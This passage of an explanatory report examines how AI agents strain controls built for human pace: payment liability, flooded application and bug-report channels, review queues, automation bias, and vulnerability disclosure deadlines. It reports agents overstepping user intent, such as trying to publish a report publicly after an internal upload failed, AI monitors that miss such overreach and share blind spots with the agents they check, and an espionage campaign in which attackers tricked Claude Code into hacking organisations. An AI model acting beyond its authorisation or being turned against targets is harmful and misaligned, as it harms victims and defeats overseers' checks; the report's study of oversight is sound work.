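The customer might try to recover the $400 from the company that provides the agent. Goodwin considers this the least settled question, because the answer depends on what the customer asked for, how the agent interpreted the request and what records exist. Signed mandates would supply some of those records. Visa already requires agent providers to register, verify the user's instruction, enforce limits that match it and keep the details of each transaction. A provider that follows Visa's rules can avoid network fines, but customers can still sue it.

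According to Callsign, UK banks must refund people up to £85,000 when fraudsters trick them into sending a bank transfer. It is unclear how that rule applies when the fraudster tricks an agent. The government's *Payments Forward Plan* includes a review of whether agent payments need new regulation. Munday maintains that whoever deploys an agent remains legally responsible for it, though with a shopping assistant that could be the customer, the provider or both.

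In a survey by the security company Darwinium, reported in American Banker's *As agentic commerce grows, risks abound*, 39% of respondents said the AI company should pay for an agent's mistake, while 20% chose the user and 14% the merchant or platform. Large merchants can already use contracts to shift some of the cost to agent providers. Small merchants seldom have the bargaining power to do this, and a payment processor can drop them if too many of their sales are disputed.

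## What happens when effort no longer limits applications, comments and reports?

The town council's consultation relies on the effort of writing a letter to limit how many arrive. Unlike a fraud check on a buyer, this kind of limit involves no measurement, so the council has no threshold to adjust if 10,000 letters arrive. Grant programs, employers and software projects that accept reports of security flaws have also relied on effort to limit demand.

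### How a tedious form sorts people

The economists Nichols and Zeckhauser argued in 1982 that a burdensome procedure can help a benefit reach the right people. Suppose a charity offers hardship grants of $500, and its application form takes five hours. Someone who is out of work values an hour at $10 and has a 50% chance of a grant, so they would spend $50 worth of time for an expected $250. A well-paid person values an hour at $60 and has a 20% chance, because the charity sometimes misjudges people's incomes. They would spend $300 worth of time for an expected $100, so they don't apply, and the charity doesn't have to check their income.

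In general, a person gains by applying if

chance of success × value of success > cost of applying

The form filters applicants only if this is true for the people the charity wants to help and false for other applicants. If an agent can fill in the form for $1, this is true for both applicants in the example.

Cheap applications also attract more applicants. If a charity has K grants worth v each, every applicant has the same chance and applying costs c, then people gain by applying until

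number of applications = K × v / c

Suppose a charity offers ten grants of $500, and people keep applying until the average payout per application falls to the cost of applying. If applying costs $50, the charity receives 100 applications. If it costs $1, the charity receives 5,000, provided that enough people hear of the grants or that one person can apply many times. The charity still gives out ten grants, but someone has to read 4,900 more applications.

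In 1992 the computer scientists Dwork and Naor proposed requiring a sender's computer to solve a moderately hard calculation before sending each email. If that took ten seconds, a person sending 20 emails a day would hardly notice, while a junk mailer could send at most 8,640 a day from each computer. The idea suits junk email because each message is worth so little. If one message in 100,000 earns $30, a calculation costing more than 0.03 cents makes the mailing unprofitable. A false claim for the $500 grant is worth $5 on average even if it has only a 1% chance of success, so the same calculation wouldn't deter it. The agent probably spends more than 0.03 cents on computing just to write the claim.

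Most of the evidence comes from people who used AI to write something and may have submitted it themselves. An agent can also find the opening, fill in the form and submit it, which removes most of the remaining effort.

### A letter that took a minute and a half

Even a small amount of effort can be informative. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied 2.7 million applications for small coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where each applicant writes a short letter and names a price. Before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, applicants spent on average about a minute and a half reading the job post and writing the letter.

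Galdin and Silbert had a language model score each letter from 0 to 18, giving extra weight to signs that the writer had read the job post. Before ChatGPT, a letter that scored one standard deviation higher (a typical amount of variation between letters) improved an applicant's chances as much as a price cut of $25.67. Employers had good reason to value tailored letters, because the same worker wrote a better-tailored letter when spending more time on it, and workers who spent more time were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating.

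By the spring and summer of 2024, the same improvement in a letter was worth only $14.85, and tailored letters no longer predicted a successful job. Among letters written with the platform's own AI tool, those that took longer scored lower. The average job received 62.7 applications, up from 28.9 before ChatGPT, though other things changed over those years, so AI may not account for the whole increase. Galdin and Silbert estimate from employers' clicks that the number of applications an employer considered rose only from about 12 to 17, so most of the extra letters probably achieved nothing.

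The researchers simulated the earlier market without letters to see who loses when letters carry no information. Employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Employers were about as well off as before, because they paid less for the weaker work. The simulation is an extreme case, since real employers in 2024 still gave letters some weight, but it suggests that skilled workers bear most of the loss.

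### Forty grant applications in one round

Research grant applications take a long time to write without AI, which is probably why the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had not limited how many a researcher could submit. In a July 2025 policy notice, NIH (2025) reported that AI tools had enabled some lead investigators to submit more than 40 distinct applications in a single round. Starting with the September 25, 2025 deadline, it accepts no more than six a year from each investigator, with exceptions for training and conference grants. WashU's *NIH Funding Policy Updates and Considerations* still lists the limit among the rules for 2026.

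The agency expected the cap to affect few people, since only a small percentage of investigators averaged more than six applications a year. Before AI, the effort of writing applications had kept nearly everyone to roughly the same limit.

NIH also refuses to consider applications that AI has substantially developed. Enforcing that rule requires detecting AI-written text, whereas enforcing the cap only requires counting applications. An investigator with 40 AI-written applications that pass for human work can still submit only six a year.

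### Bug reports got worse, then much better

curl is a free program for transferring data, and billions of phones, cars and servers contain a copy. In 2019 its small team of maintainers began paying for reports of security flaws. The program led to 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and cost over $100,000. For years more than 15% of reports described a real vulnerability, but in 2025 fewer than 5% did. Many of the rest were plausible inventions by language models, and some took the maintainers a long time to disprove.

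Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, tried several milder remedies before the project stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026. According to the news site LWN, a form that asked reporters to declare their use of AI worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting it. Bans did little because a banned user could open a new account the next day.

The reports then improved. *High-Quality Chaos*, an April 2026 post on Stenberg's blog, describes them as mostly very good, though almost all involved AI. They were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, and 15% to 16% described real vulnerabilities. If 100 reports in 2025 contained at most five real vulnerabilities, the 200 that arrived in the same amount of time in 2026 contained about 31, at least six times as many.

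Removing the reward may have discouraged people who were guessing, but it doesn't explain why the remaining reports became so good. When asked on a social network what curl had changed, bagder, apparently Stenberg, replied that the tools had changed, not curl. In an informal poll, people from more than two dozen other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg they saw the same trend. This suggests that better AI was the main cause, since curl's decision to stop paying could hardly have improved reports to Firefox.

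Stenberg (2026) writes in *ignore the slop* that by October, invented reports had practically disappeared, and AI had played some part in every one of the hundreds of reports from recent months. About ten new reports arrived each day for several days that month. People kept advising the project to ignore anything made with AI, but Stenberg rejects this advice because the flaws are real and ignoring them would leave users vulnerable.

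Following that advice could have meant missing an important report. Stenberg wrote that curl's October release fixed 22 vulnerabilities, including one of high severity, a grade the project had given only twice since 2021. A researcher at Anthropic had found that flaw with the company's automated scanner.

### Comments from people who hadn't written them

Developers can check a bug report against the program, but a public comment often expresses only a preference, which leaves officials less to check beyond whether a real person sent it.

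Canary Media's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules* recounts how the Los Angeles area's air quality regulator considered rules to phase out gas-powered appliances in June 2025. Its board rejected them by seven votes to five after receiving more than 20,000 opposing comments, a number that a spokesperson called unusually high. A Los Angeles Times investigation, republished by GovTech, traced the comments to CiviClick, a company that advertises an AI-powered platform for "grassroots" advocacy. A public affairs consultant has taken credit for the campaign.

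Staff contacted a sample of the supposed commenters, and at least three said they had not written to the agency or knew nothing about the message, according to CleanTechnica's *Advocates call on California attorney general, LA district attorney to investigate* (2026). CleanTechnica also reports that CiviClick faces similar allegations over gas projects in North Carolina.

Based on the three denials, some comments were probably false, but three is too few to estimate how many. Other residents may have opposed the rules and been glad to let software write for them. It is also unclear whether the comments changed anyone's vote, though one switched vote would have produced a tie.

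Advocacy groups sent form letters long before AI existed. Officials could recognize identical letters and treat them as one campaign, but a language model can word every letter differently. The number of distinct letters used to indicate roughly how many people cared enough to write, but now a campaign with a list of names and a small budget can produce just as many.

### Some of the new demand was always there

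Effort also keeps out people the gate should let in. A parent with two jobs has few spare hours and may value each at $60. If that parent has the same 50% chance of a hardship grant as the applicant who is out of work, the time the form takes is worth $300, more than the expected $250, so the parent doesn't apply. An unemployed applicant who reads little English and would need 30 hours doesn't apply either. An agent that fills in the form for $1 lets both apply, so some of the 5,000 forms come from people the charity always meant to help.

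Research on job applications gives this argument partial support. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) found that access to Freelancer.com's writing tool increased applicants' chances of a callback and improved weaker writers' letters most. But *Labor market signals* (2026) found that AI improved weaker applicants' letters but didn't get them more interviews, because the improvements were in standardized passages that mattered less to recruiters. Better writing seems to help only where employers pay attention to it.

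Galdin and Silbert found that before ChatGPT, employers on the platform showed no clear preference for letters with general strengths such as clear English and a professional tone. Employers did reward signs that the applicant had understood the job. Poor English alone may therefore not have excluded many people, although writing a tailored letter in a second language presumably takes longer.

The evidence doesn't support treating AI-assisted grant applications as junk. *The Rise of Large Language Models and the Direction and Impact* (2026) examined funded and rejected proposals from two large US universities between 2023 and 2025. High AI involvement was associated with a chance of NIH funding about four percentage points higher than low involvement, even among proposals from the same investigator. There was no detectable difference at the National Science Foundation. Funding shows that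 reviewers liked a proposal, but it is weaker evidence that the research was worth funding. We also can't learn much from two universities about the investigators who submitted 40 applications at once.

curl has the best evidence on merit, because its maintainers test each claim. In November 2026, Anthropic's scanner sent the project 45 suspected vulnerabilities in one email. The maintainers confirmed five, classed 36 as ordinary bugs and found no real problem in the other four. So 41 of the 45 findings had some merit, though most were less serious than the scanner had rated them.

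A correct report may still not be worth the trouble. Stenberg (2026) writes in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* that many recent reports describe odd combinations of settings that nobody is likely to use, and that issuing a formal warning about them creates work around the world without protecting anyone. Still, the share of curl's reports that were real more than tripled within about a year. A project that had decided in 2025 to discard AI-written reports would have been discarding mostly good ones by spring.

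### Who pays for a new gate?

An organization that can no longer rely on effort can limit demand in other ways, and each puts the cost on different people.

| Response | Who bears most of the cost | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Cap per person | Prolific honest applicants | Groups that apply under several names |
| Fee | Everyone, especially people with little money | Anyone who expects to gain more than the fee |
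| Refundable deposit | People who make honest mistakes, and staff who decide on refunds | Anyone with a good enough chance of being right |
| Invitation or vouching | Newcomers without contacts | Friends of existing members |
| Closing the channel | People whom the reports or applications would have helped | Whoever has another way in |

Caps work best where identities are hard to invent. Becoming an NIH investigator takes a career and usually an institution, whereas anyone with an email address can submit a report to curl. Even so, under NIH's limit of six applications per investigator per year, a laboratory with five eligible investigators could submit 30. NIH's *What We Heard From You Regarding the Proposed Cap* (2026) describes this problem in responses about a different cap, on how many grants one researcher may hold at once. Respondents worried that researchers could hand the formal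 leadership of a project to others while keeping control of it, and that they would become reluctant to join colleagues' applications. The six-application limit could cause the same reluctance, since it also covers applications with several lead investigators.

curl uses a more flexible cap for proposed code changes. After a steep rise in AI-assisted proposals, it cut the number that one contributor may have open to two, as Stenberg's newsletter *Daniel's week* for October 24, 2026 explains. The limit applies whether or not the contributor used AI. There is no yearly total, so someone whose changes are good enough for quick acceptance can keep sending more, and someone who sends poor work has to wait.

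Money can replace effort, but the amount has to suit the reward. Say a project pays $500 for a real vulnerability and takes a $25 deposit, which it keeps if the report is false. If q is the chance that a report is right and writing it costs almost nothing, the reporter expects to gain when

q × 500 > (1 − q) × 25

which is true when q is above about 4.8%. That is close to the share of curl's reports that were real in 2025, so such a deposit might have deterred many of the people who were guessing. It wouldn't have deterred the typical reporter of 2026, who was right about 15% of the time, and the project wouldn't have wanted it to. A $25 fee has almost the same break-even point, 5%, but it also charges people for being right.

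A deposit doesn't save the maintainers from reading a report, because they have to judge it before they can return the money. The curl team considered charging reporters and decided against it. Collecting payments from many countries and handling disputes would have added work, and a charge would have kept out some people with real findings. A fee for comments would be even harder for a public agency to defend, because it would give people with money more of a voice.

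Under a vouching system, an existing member vouches for each newcomer and loses standing if the newcomer sends in junk. That gives members a reason to be careful, but it would have suited curl badly, because most of its reports come from people the team has never heard of. Hiring by track record creates a similar barrier. *Signaling in the Age of AI* found that employers gave past work on the platform more weight as cover letters became less informative. In Galdin and Silbert's later sample, 84% of applicants had not yet won a job there. Visible details such as reputation explained only about 3% of the differences in ability that letters used to signal, so employers who depend on those details will overlook many good newcomers.

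Of these responses, only closing the channel reliably gives reviewers a rest. In July 2026, curl refused all vulnerability reports except those from customers with paid support contracts, an exception that attracted no new customers. The maintainers caught up on other work, and Stenberg called it possibly the project's best decision in a long while. No emergency occurred, but users bore the risk that a serious flaw would go unreported for a month. Regulators are usually less free to do this, because the law often requires them to take comments before making a rule.

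Since October 26, curl has asked people to report minor vulnerabilities in public, where volunteers can help to assess and fix them. More than 90% of the reports it received in recent years fell below high severity, so the change covers most of the work. Attackers can read the reports too, and Stenberg concedes that this gives them slightly longer to exploit a flaw before users receive the fix. Each report still takes as much work as before, and the project is counting on more volunteers to do it.

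## Can human reviewers keep up with what agents produce?

curl could refuse reports from strangers for a month, but a company can't easily refuse work from its own employees. When those employees use agents, somebody still has to approve the code, payments and analyses that come out, and the company often relies on that approval as its last check.

### How a review queue grows

Take a reviewer who spends six minutes on each item and can therefore handle ten an hour. Items don't arrive at even intervals, so some have to wait even when fewer than ten arrive in an average hour. In the simplest queueing model, the gaps between arrivals and the review times both vary at random, and one reviewer takes the items in order. If λ items arrive per hour and the reviewer can handle μ, then

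average time in the system = 1 / (μ − λ)

This time includes the review itself. With μ = 10, an item takes half an hour on average at 8 arrivals an hour, two hours at 9.5 and ten hours at 9.9. Increasing arrivals by less than a quarter, from 8 to 9.9 an hour, therefore makes the average item take 20 times as long. There is very little room to add agents even when a reviewer is free for a fifth of the day, though a manager who sees that free time may think there is room for another one or two.

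At 30 arrivals an hour, the formula no longer applies because the backlog grows by 20 items every hour. After an eight-hour day, the reviewer is 160 items behind, which is two working days of review. One reviewer can keep up only by giving each item two minutes instead of six. Four reviewers sharing the queue could spend the full six minutes on each item and return the average item about nine minutes after it arrives, but the company would have to pay three more people.

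Suppose 1% of items are bad, a six-minute check catches 90% of those, and a two-minute check catches 60%. A reviewer who checks ten items an hour misses one bad item in 100 hours. At 30 items an hour, with two minutes for each, the reviewer misses 12 in the same time, so tripling the volume multiplies the misses by twelve. Checking ten items properly and approving the other 20 unread would be worse, with 21 misses. Rushing is better than leaving items unread as long as the quick check catches more than 30% of bad items.

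The backlog stays limited if each agent stops until its user has checked its last step. If an agent works for ten minutes and then needs two minutes of attention, one person can keep at most six agents busy. With 25 agents, each one works for only 10 of every 50 minutes and spends the other 40 (80% of the time) waiting for or getting its user's attention.

### More output than anyone can read

The most detailed figures come from *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), a study of the AI company's staff. By August, the agents employees directed were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that agents spent 80% of the elapsed time in their sessions waiting for a person. That happens to match the 25-agent example, but it doesn't mean that each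 employee runs 25 agents, because an agent also waits while its user is at lunch.

An unchecked agent is also safest when it waits. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, points out that the study doesn't discuss whether keeping the agents busy matters to the business. The risk is that people will be tempted to check idle agents less so they can put them to work.

Hochstein also gives the study's estimates of how long employees would need to read everything their agents write in a week, at 250 words a minute. The estimates are 12 hours in marketing and communications, 26 in legal and policy work, 43 in finance, and 424 in engineering and research, which is more than the 168 hours in a week. An engineer who spent 40 hours a week just reading could get through about 9% of the output.

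Much of what an agent writes is probably intermediate work that nobody needs to see, and managers don't read every word their staff write either. But checking code for mistakes is slower than reading ordinary prose at 250 words a minute. Employees therefore have to choose what to read, and the agents give them little help in choosing. One engineer complained that agents ask for trivial help as urgently as they report an emergency. The share of employees' sessions devoted to managing agents has risen from 10% to 22%.

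Code changes have grown even faster. Anthropic (2026) reports that it merged (added to its shared code) an average of about 2,500 changes a day in May and over 30,000 a day as of September, which overwhelmed tools built for "human scale". *Redesigning source control at Anthropic* (Willison, 2026) describes a chart that shows about 17,000 a day in early September and a peak of 30,401 on September 9, so 30,000 may be closer to a busy day than to an average. At ten minutes each, reviewing 30,000 changes would take 5,000 hours, or a full working day for 625 of Anthropic's roughly 3,500 employees.

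This growth doesn't seem to have produced much obviously bad code. According to PyTorchKR's *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of the workforce study, Anthropic's engineers deleted or reversed code written by agents no more often than code written by people. But those rates count only problems that somebody noticed, and a security flaw can go unnoticed for years.

Anthropic is unusual because it makes the agents and its staff use them for nearly everything. At mabl (2026), a software-testing company, code changes rose from 811 to 2,068 between one 90-day period and the next, while reviews not quite doubled, so each change received over a fifth fewer reviews. But the changes were also smaller, and the total amount of code not quite doubled either, so review per line may have stayed about the same. Honeycomb's *30 to 70 PRs a Day* describes growth in daily code changes at another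 software company. Seventy ten-minute reviews take less than 12 hours, which a team can share. In data from Jellyfish's *AI Agent Autonomy*, half of Claude Code sessions lasted a minute or less and only 1% lasted more than 27 minutes.

Even so, a few heavy users can create a lot of work for everyone else. Anthropic interviewed staff at 58 US companies, and a Chinese account of the results, 虎嗅网's *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录，请甩给你那位沉迷AI提效的老板* (2026), describes what some of them called a "Claude grenade", in which an employee sends colleagues a long document written by an agent, such as seven pages of instructions for the IT department. Sending it may take seconds, but each recipient needs more than ten minutes to work out what it means. One person told colleagues in a group chat that they wouldn't read AI-written emails, which reduces the amount to review but leaves those emails unchecked.

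### Experts who go along with the agent

A reviewer with plenty of time may still fail to provide an independent check. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, an Anthropic-funded study of 50 professional analysts. Each analyst used Claude Code for about an hour to work out whether a fictional farming cooperative should expand or end an advisory program. The task required four choices, each between two defensible methods. One choice was whether to measure a farm's success by crop per hectare or by crop per dollar of operating costs (Turner, 2026, *AI advice and expert judgment*).

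A coin flip decided which option the agent would favor for each choice. The agent made an honest case for that option, and the analysts didn't know about the coin flip. They chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if its preference had no effect. When they later justified their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments and only 15% mentioned the agent.

The effect on the final recommendation was less clear. The agent's preference for a recommendation raised the chance of that recommendation by 17 percentage points, which could be luck in a sample of 50. But the four earlier coin flips alone predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. Herdağdelen and colleagues treat that result as exploratory. It suggests that an agent can steer a conclusion through the earlier choice of methods.

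The coin flips make this strong evidence that the agent caused the choices. The analysts may not have been careless, since both options were reasonable and taking the agent's advice could be a sensible way to save time. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) notes that the analysts were new to farming and worked with invented data. Nearly a third had two years' experience or less. Lasser (2026), in *Will we soon vote on system prompts for governments?*, calls the task low-stakes and fairly value-neutral, and suspects that people are harder to sway when they care about the outcome.

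According to KIberblick, analysts who started with their own view switched sides 60% of the time when the agent disagreed. In 39% of the decisions, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. The finished report contained no mistakes for a manager to find, but the manager would be wrong to treat the analyst's signature as a second opinion.

When the researchers gave the agent no side to favor, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs. Random choice would produce any given set of five about 3% of the time. If a hundred organizations had analysts use this agent to study the same program, most of the reports might agree, and readers could mistake that agreement for independent confirmation.

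The researchers suggest that agents should present the best case for each option, or ask for the analyst's view before giving their own. Both would take more of the analyst's time, and the trial did not test whether either would help.

### What a 97% approval rate means

Programming agents often ask permission before they run a command. Users who see many of these prompts can start clicking "approve" without reading them. This is a form of alert fatigue, in which people pay less attention to warnings the more of them they see. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the approval rate at 93%. A later article, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), put it at 97%.

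A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because most commands are harmless. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of all commands and a person who never looks approves 100%. Users who approve 97% reject 30 commands in every 1,000, far more than the one that is dangerous. That 97% could come from a user who reads everything and rejects the worst 3%, or from one who rejects 3% at random.

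Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes. Anthropic takes this as a sign that they examine plans more closely than individual commands, and it may be right. But users can also reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, and they rarely have a preference about a routine command such as listing the files in a folder.

A company can learn more by planting errors. It inserts items it knows are bad, makes sure they can't do damage, and counts how many the reviewers catch. If the reviewers catch 40 out of 50, their true catch rate for that kind of error is probably between 67% and 89%. The planted errors have to resemble real ones, and reviewers mustn't be able to recognize them as a test.

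Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid testers, replacing one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. The decline is better evidence of fatigue than the approval rate is, because a fixed lack of skill or interest would have affected early and late prompts equally.

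The 13.6% figure may not apply to ordinary users. The testers worked in a test environment, where a bad command couldn't damage anything of their own. Anthropic also used the results to promote a feature that replaces most permission prompts. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful. Many real users also avoid the prompts altogether, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks turned off.

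The time spent on each item can also expose careless review. At 250 words a minute, a 500-word change takes two minutes to read, so a reviewer who approves it in five seconds hasn't read it all. A slow approval proves less, since the reviewer may have been doing something else. A company could also show reviewers the same item twice to see how consistent they are. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (Zhang, Wang and Chen, 2025) found that scientists' scores for the same research idea shifted over time, so some disagreement between reviewers is noise.

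Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it independently. Researchers studied it long before AI agents, and experience doesn't reliably protect against it. The Transmitter describes a study in which 50 professionals read mammograms with and without computer assistance. The six most skilled readers found fewer of the difficult cancers when they had the computer's help. Six is a small group, and the computer was marking images rather than acting on its own, but if the effect is real, assigning the best reviewers to check agents may help less than expected. In another study, a manipulated asking price influenced experienced real estate agents' valuations as much as students', but the professionals mostly denied it. Planting errors in an AI agent's work is therefore a better way to test whether reviewers over-rely on it than asking them.

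### Ways to stretch review capacity

The table compares five ways to cope for the reviewer described earlier, who receives 30 items an hour, 1% of them bad, and can check ten properly. A proper check is again assumed to catch 90% of bad items and a quick one 60%. The AI reviewer is assumed to have the error rates that Anthropic measured for its own AI reviewer, described below.

| Response | Items a person checks per hour | Bad items missed in 100 hours |
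|---|---|---|
| Check everything quickly | 30 | 12 |
| Check a random third properly | 10 | 21 |
| Check the riskiest fifth, if it holds 80% of the bad items | 6 | 8 |
| Check only what an AI reviewer flags | 0.4 | 8 |
| Limit production to 9 items an hour | 9 | 1 |

**Review by risk** does well here because of the assumption that the riskiest fifth contains most of the bad items. Claude Code's auto mode sorts actions similarly. The agent can read files without a check, and can also edit files inside the user's project because the user can undo those edits. Most other actions go to an AI reviewer.

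Sorting by risk works less well when harm builds up from small steps. In the trial with the analysts, a company would naturally have treated the final recommendation as high-risk and the choice of crop measure as a technical detail. But such details had largely determined the recommendation before it reached a reviewer. The company also shouldn't let the agent set the risk level, because agents judge urgency badly.

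Random sampling misses more than any other method in the table, but it is useful for estimating how common errors are. If a company reads a random 5% of its changes, it has a better than 99% chance of seeing a fault that occurs in 100 of them, but only a 5% chance of seeing a single disastrous change. Sampling can therefore catch the repeated mistakes that copies of one model tend to make, but it offers little protection against a rare event. Even if a sample of 300 changes contains no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1%, which at 30,000 changes a day would be 300 bad ones.

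### When another AI does the first review

The AI reviewer in Claude Code's auto mode works in two stages. A fast filter gives a yes-or-no answer and leans toward blocking. If the filter flags an action, the model reasons through the case before making a final decision. On 10,000 real actions by employees' agents, the filter alone wrongly stopped 8.5% of harmless actions, while both stages together stopped 0.4%. A person would have had to deal with 850 false alarms from the filter alone, or 40 from the two stages together.

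The second stage also lets more harm through. Anthropic collected 52 real actions in which an agent went beyond what its user wanted. The filter missed 6.6% of them, and the full system missed 17%. With so few cases, the full system's true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a request to "clean up" code doesn't authorize an agent to overwrite the code's history.

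The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's commands, but Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't talk the reviewer into a bad decision. In one case, the reviewer blocked an agent that tried to publish a report on a public site after failing to upload it to an internal drive. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system falls back to asking a person.

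The AI reviewer blocked 937 of the 1,053 planted commands, far more than the testers did. It blocked 800 that the testers had approved, while the testers caught only six of the 116 it had allowed. Requiring both checks would therefore have reduced the misses only from 116 to 110. The two checks tended to miss the same commands. The testers caught about 15% of the commands that the AI reviewer blocked, but only 5% of those it allowed. If the errors had been independent, the testers would have been expected to catch about 16 of the 116.

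An AI reviewer may share even more blind spots with the agent it checks, especially if both run on the same model. A test on artificial errors can understate the share of the agent's own mistakes that the reviewer misses. Anthropic's reviewer missed 5.7% of artificial attempts to leak data, but its miss rate on agents' real overreaching was three times as high. The two sets contain different kinds of action, so shared blind spots are only one possible reason for the gap.

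Switching to another company's model may not help much, because models from different companies make many of the same errors. They can also share preferences that people don't have. In *Who Prefers Structured Reasoning?*, AI judges built on models from three developers all preferred reports written with one method, while four human experts were divided. Neither the AI judges' agreement nor the opinions of four experts can establish which reports were better.

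A company can use the reviewer's time better by combining AI review with random human checks. In the table, the AI reviewer flags about one item every three hours, which leaves the human reviewer free for nearly the whole day. If that person spends the time checking a random sample of what the AI approved, misses fall from about eight to six per 100 hours, and the company learns what kinds of error the AI overlooks. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

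### Limiting what agents produce

The last row of the table has by far the fewest misses, because the reviewer can check everything. A company can get that result by capping the number of items that await review, as curl does with proposed code changes. An agent that reaches the cap has to wait, so items can't keep arriving faster than the reviewer can check them. With the cap, the agents produce 21 fewer items an hour than they could.

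A cap on the number of items also gives employees a reason to bundle several changes into one item. If each item then takes 18 minutes to check instead of six, a limit of nine an hour allows almost three times as much work as the reviewer can handle. Limiting the estimated review time would avoid this, but someone has to make the estimate, and an employee in a hurry will tend to underestimate.

A cap also only works if people keep to it. One Anthropic employee described an "eternal pressure" to move fast and use Claude for everything. Under that kind of pressure, staff can get around a cap by approving items faster, which brings back the two-minute review. A company that sets a cap would therefore also need to plant errors occasionally to check whether reviewers are using the time it gives them.

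## Are waiting periods, deadlines and undo windows still long enough?

Many controls are lengths of time. A security team allows itself a day to look into an alarm, a software maker gets 90 days to fix a flaw before the finder publishes it, and a hosting service keeps deleted data for 48 hours in case the owner wants it back. People chose these numbers based on how fast other people attack systems, fix flaws and notice mistakes.

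Agents don't speed up all of those activities equally, so the right length for a delay depends on who can use the time. An intruder can keep working until someone reads the alarm, so that delay should be as short as possible. A longer window is safer for deleted data, because the owner can still recover it while it stays in storage. Repair deadlines are harder to set, because the software maker and any attackers are working at the same time.

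### Intruders who finish before morning

In September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage campaign that it attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers had tricked Claude Code into attacking about 30 organizations, and succeeded against a few of them. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the AI did 80% to 90% of the work.

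According to the report, finding a way in took the AI one to four hours, plus two to ten minutes of human review. Extracting data from a database took two to six hours, plus five to twenty minutes of review. Together these two stages took about three to ten and a half hours, though a whole intrusion took longer because it had other stages. An intruder who ran these two stages back to back from 6 p.m. would finish them by 4:30 a.m., before a team that works office hours had read any alarms.

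Anthropic first reported that the AI made thousands of requests per second, then corrected this a day later to thousands of requests, often several per second. At two per second, 5,000 requests take about 42 minutes. No person could keep up that rate, but ordinary attack software has long been faster. The bigger change was that the AI also interpreted the results and chose what to try next, so the attackers had to make only four to six important decisions in each campaign.

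The sustained activity eventually triggered detection, so the AI's pace may have helped the defenders. But the response still depended on people, and Anthropic spent ten days mapping the campaign, banning accounts as it found them. It hasn't said how long the attackers worked before it noticed them, so outsiders can't calculate the full exposure.

Defenders can respond faster if software takes a first step that is easy to reverse, such as pausing an account, and a person investigates afterward. Suppose an intruder would do $3,000 of damage before anyone looked, and wrongly pausing an honest customer costs $20. If p is the chance that the account belongs to an intruder, pausing it pays when

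p × 3,000 > (1 − p) × 20

which is true when p is above about 0.7%. If the software permanently deleted the account instead, and a wrong deletion cost $1,000, p would have to be above 25%. A reversible response can therefore start on much weaker evidence. It also creates work, because at a p of 0.7% the software pauses about 150 honest customers for every intruder, and someone has to restore their accounts.

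### Ninety days to repair a flaw

Someone who finds a security flaw in another organization's software usually reports it privately, then publishes the details after a deadline even if no fix exists. The deadline is usually 90 days. The initial secrecy keeps the flaw from attackers, and the deadline gives the software maker a reason to hurry. Project Zero (2019), a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, reported that one company's responses became 40% faster over seven years. The team extended its deadlines in only 10 of 2,103 cases. Since 2021 it has also given users 30 days to install a fix before publishing the details, an arrangement Willis (2025) calls "90+30".

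Waiting 90 days to disclose a software flaw is safe only if nobody else finds it in the meantime. In November 2026, Project Zero and Anthropic both concluded that they could no longer count on that. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, reports that Project Zero now finds several flaws a week in software where it once found a few a year, and that attackers can work out a flaw from its fix almost immediately. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) describes rediscovery becoming more common, because a flaw that one model can find is increasingly likely to be found by someone using another. Neither announcement gives a figure for how often this happens.

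An invented example shows how much the rate matters. Suppose software makers fix 60 of every 100 reported flaws within 30 days (after 15 days on average), another 30 within 90 days (after 60 days on average), and the last 10 later. Attackers can find a flaw themselves or read about it when the finder publishes it. The table shows how many flaws attackers learn of before a fix exists.

| Chance per day that attackers find a given flaw | 90-day deadline | 30-day deadline, repairs no faster | 30-day deadline, 90 flaws fixed in time |
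|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 13 | 41 | 11 |
| 1% | 32 | 48 | 23 |

When attackers rarely found the same flaws, a 30-day deadline would have helped little even if makers had responded with much faster repairs, and would have done great harm if they hadn't. If attackers find the same flaws at a rate of 1% a day, the shorter deadline keeps nine more flaws from them when makers speed up, but reveals 16 more when makers don't. To break even, makers would have to fix about 79 flaws before the deadline, compared with 60 if they don't speed up.

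Project Zero is shortening its deadline in steps to give makers time to improve. It kept the deadline at 90 days in November 2026 and will cut it to 60 days on February 2, 2027, and to 30 days on January 3, 2028. Makers had warned that an immediate cut would expose unfixed flaws to attackers. They also worried that staff would fix a flaw with a deadline before a more serious one that had none, and that companies unable to meet the deadline would stop trying.

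Anthropic is moving faster. For flaws it reports from January 1, 2027, it will allow 30 days for those of high or critical severity and 45 days for the rest. It will negotiate longer periods for software that is hard to update, such as critical infrastructure.

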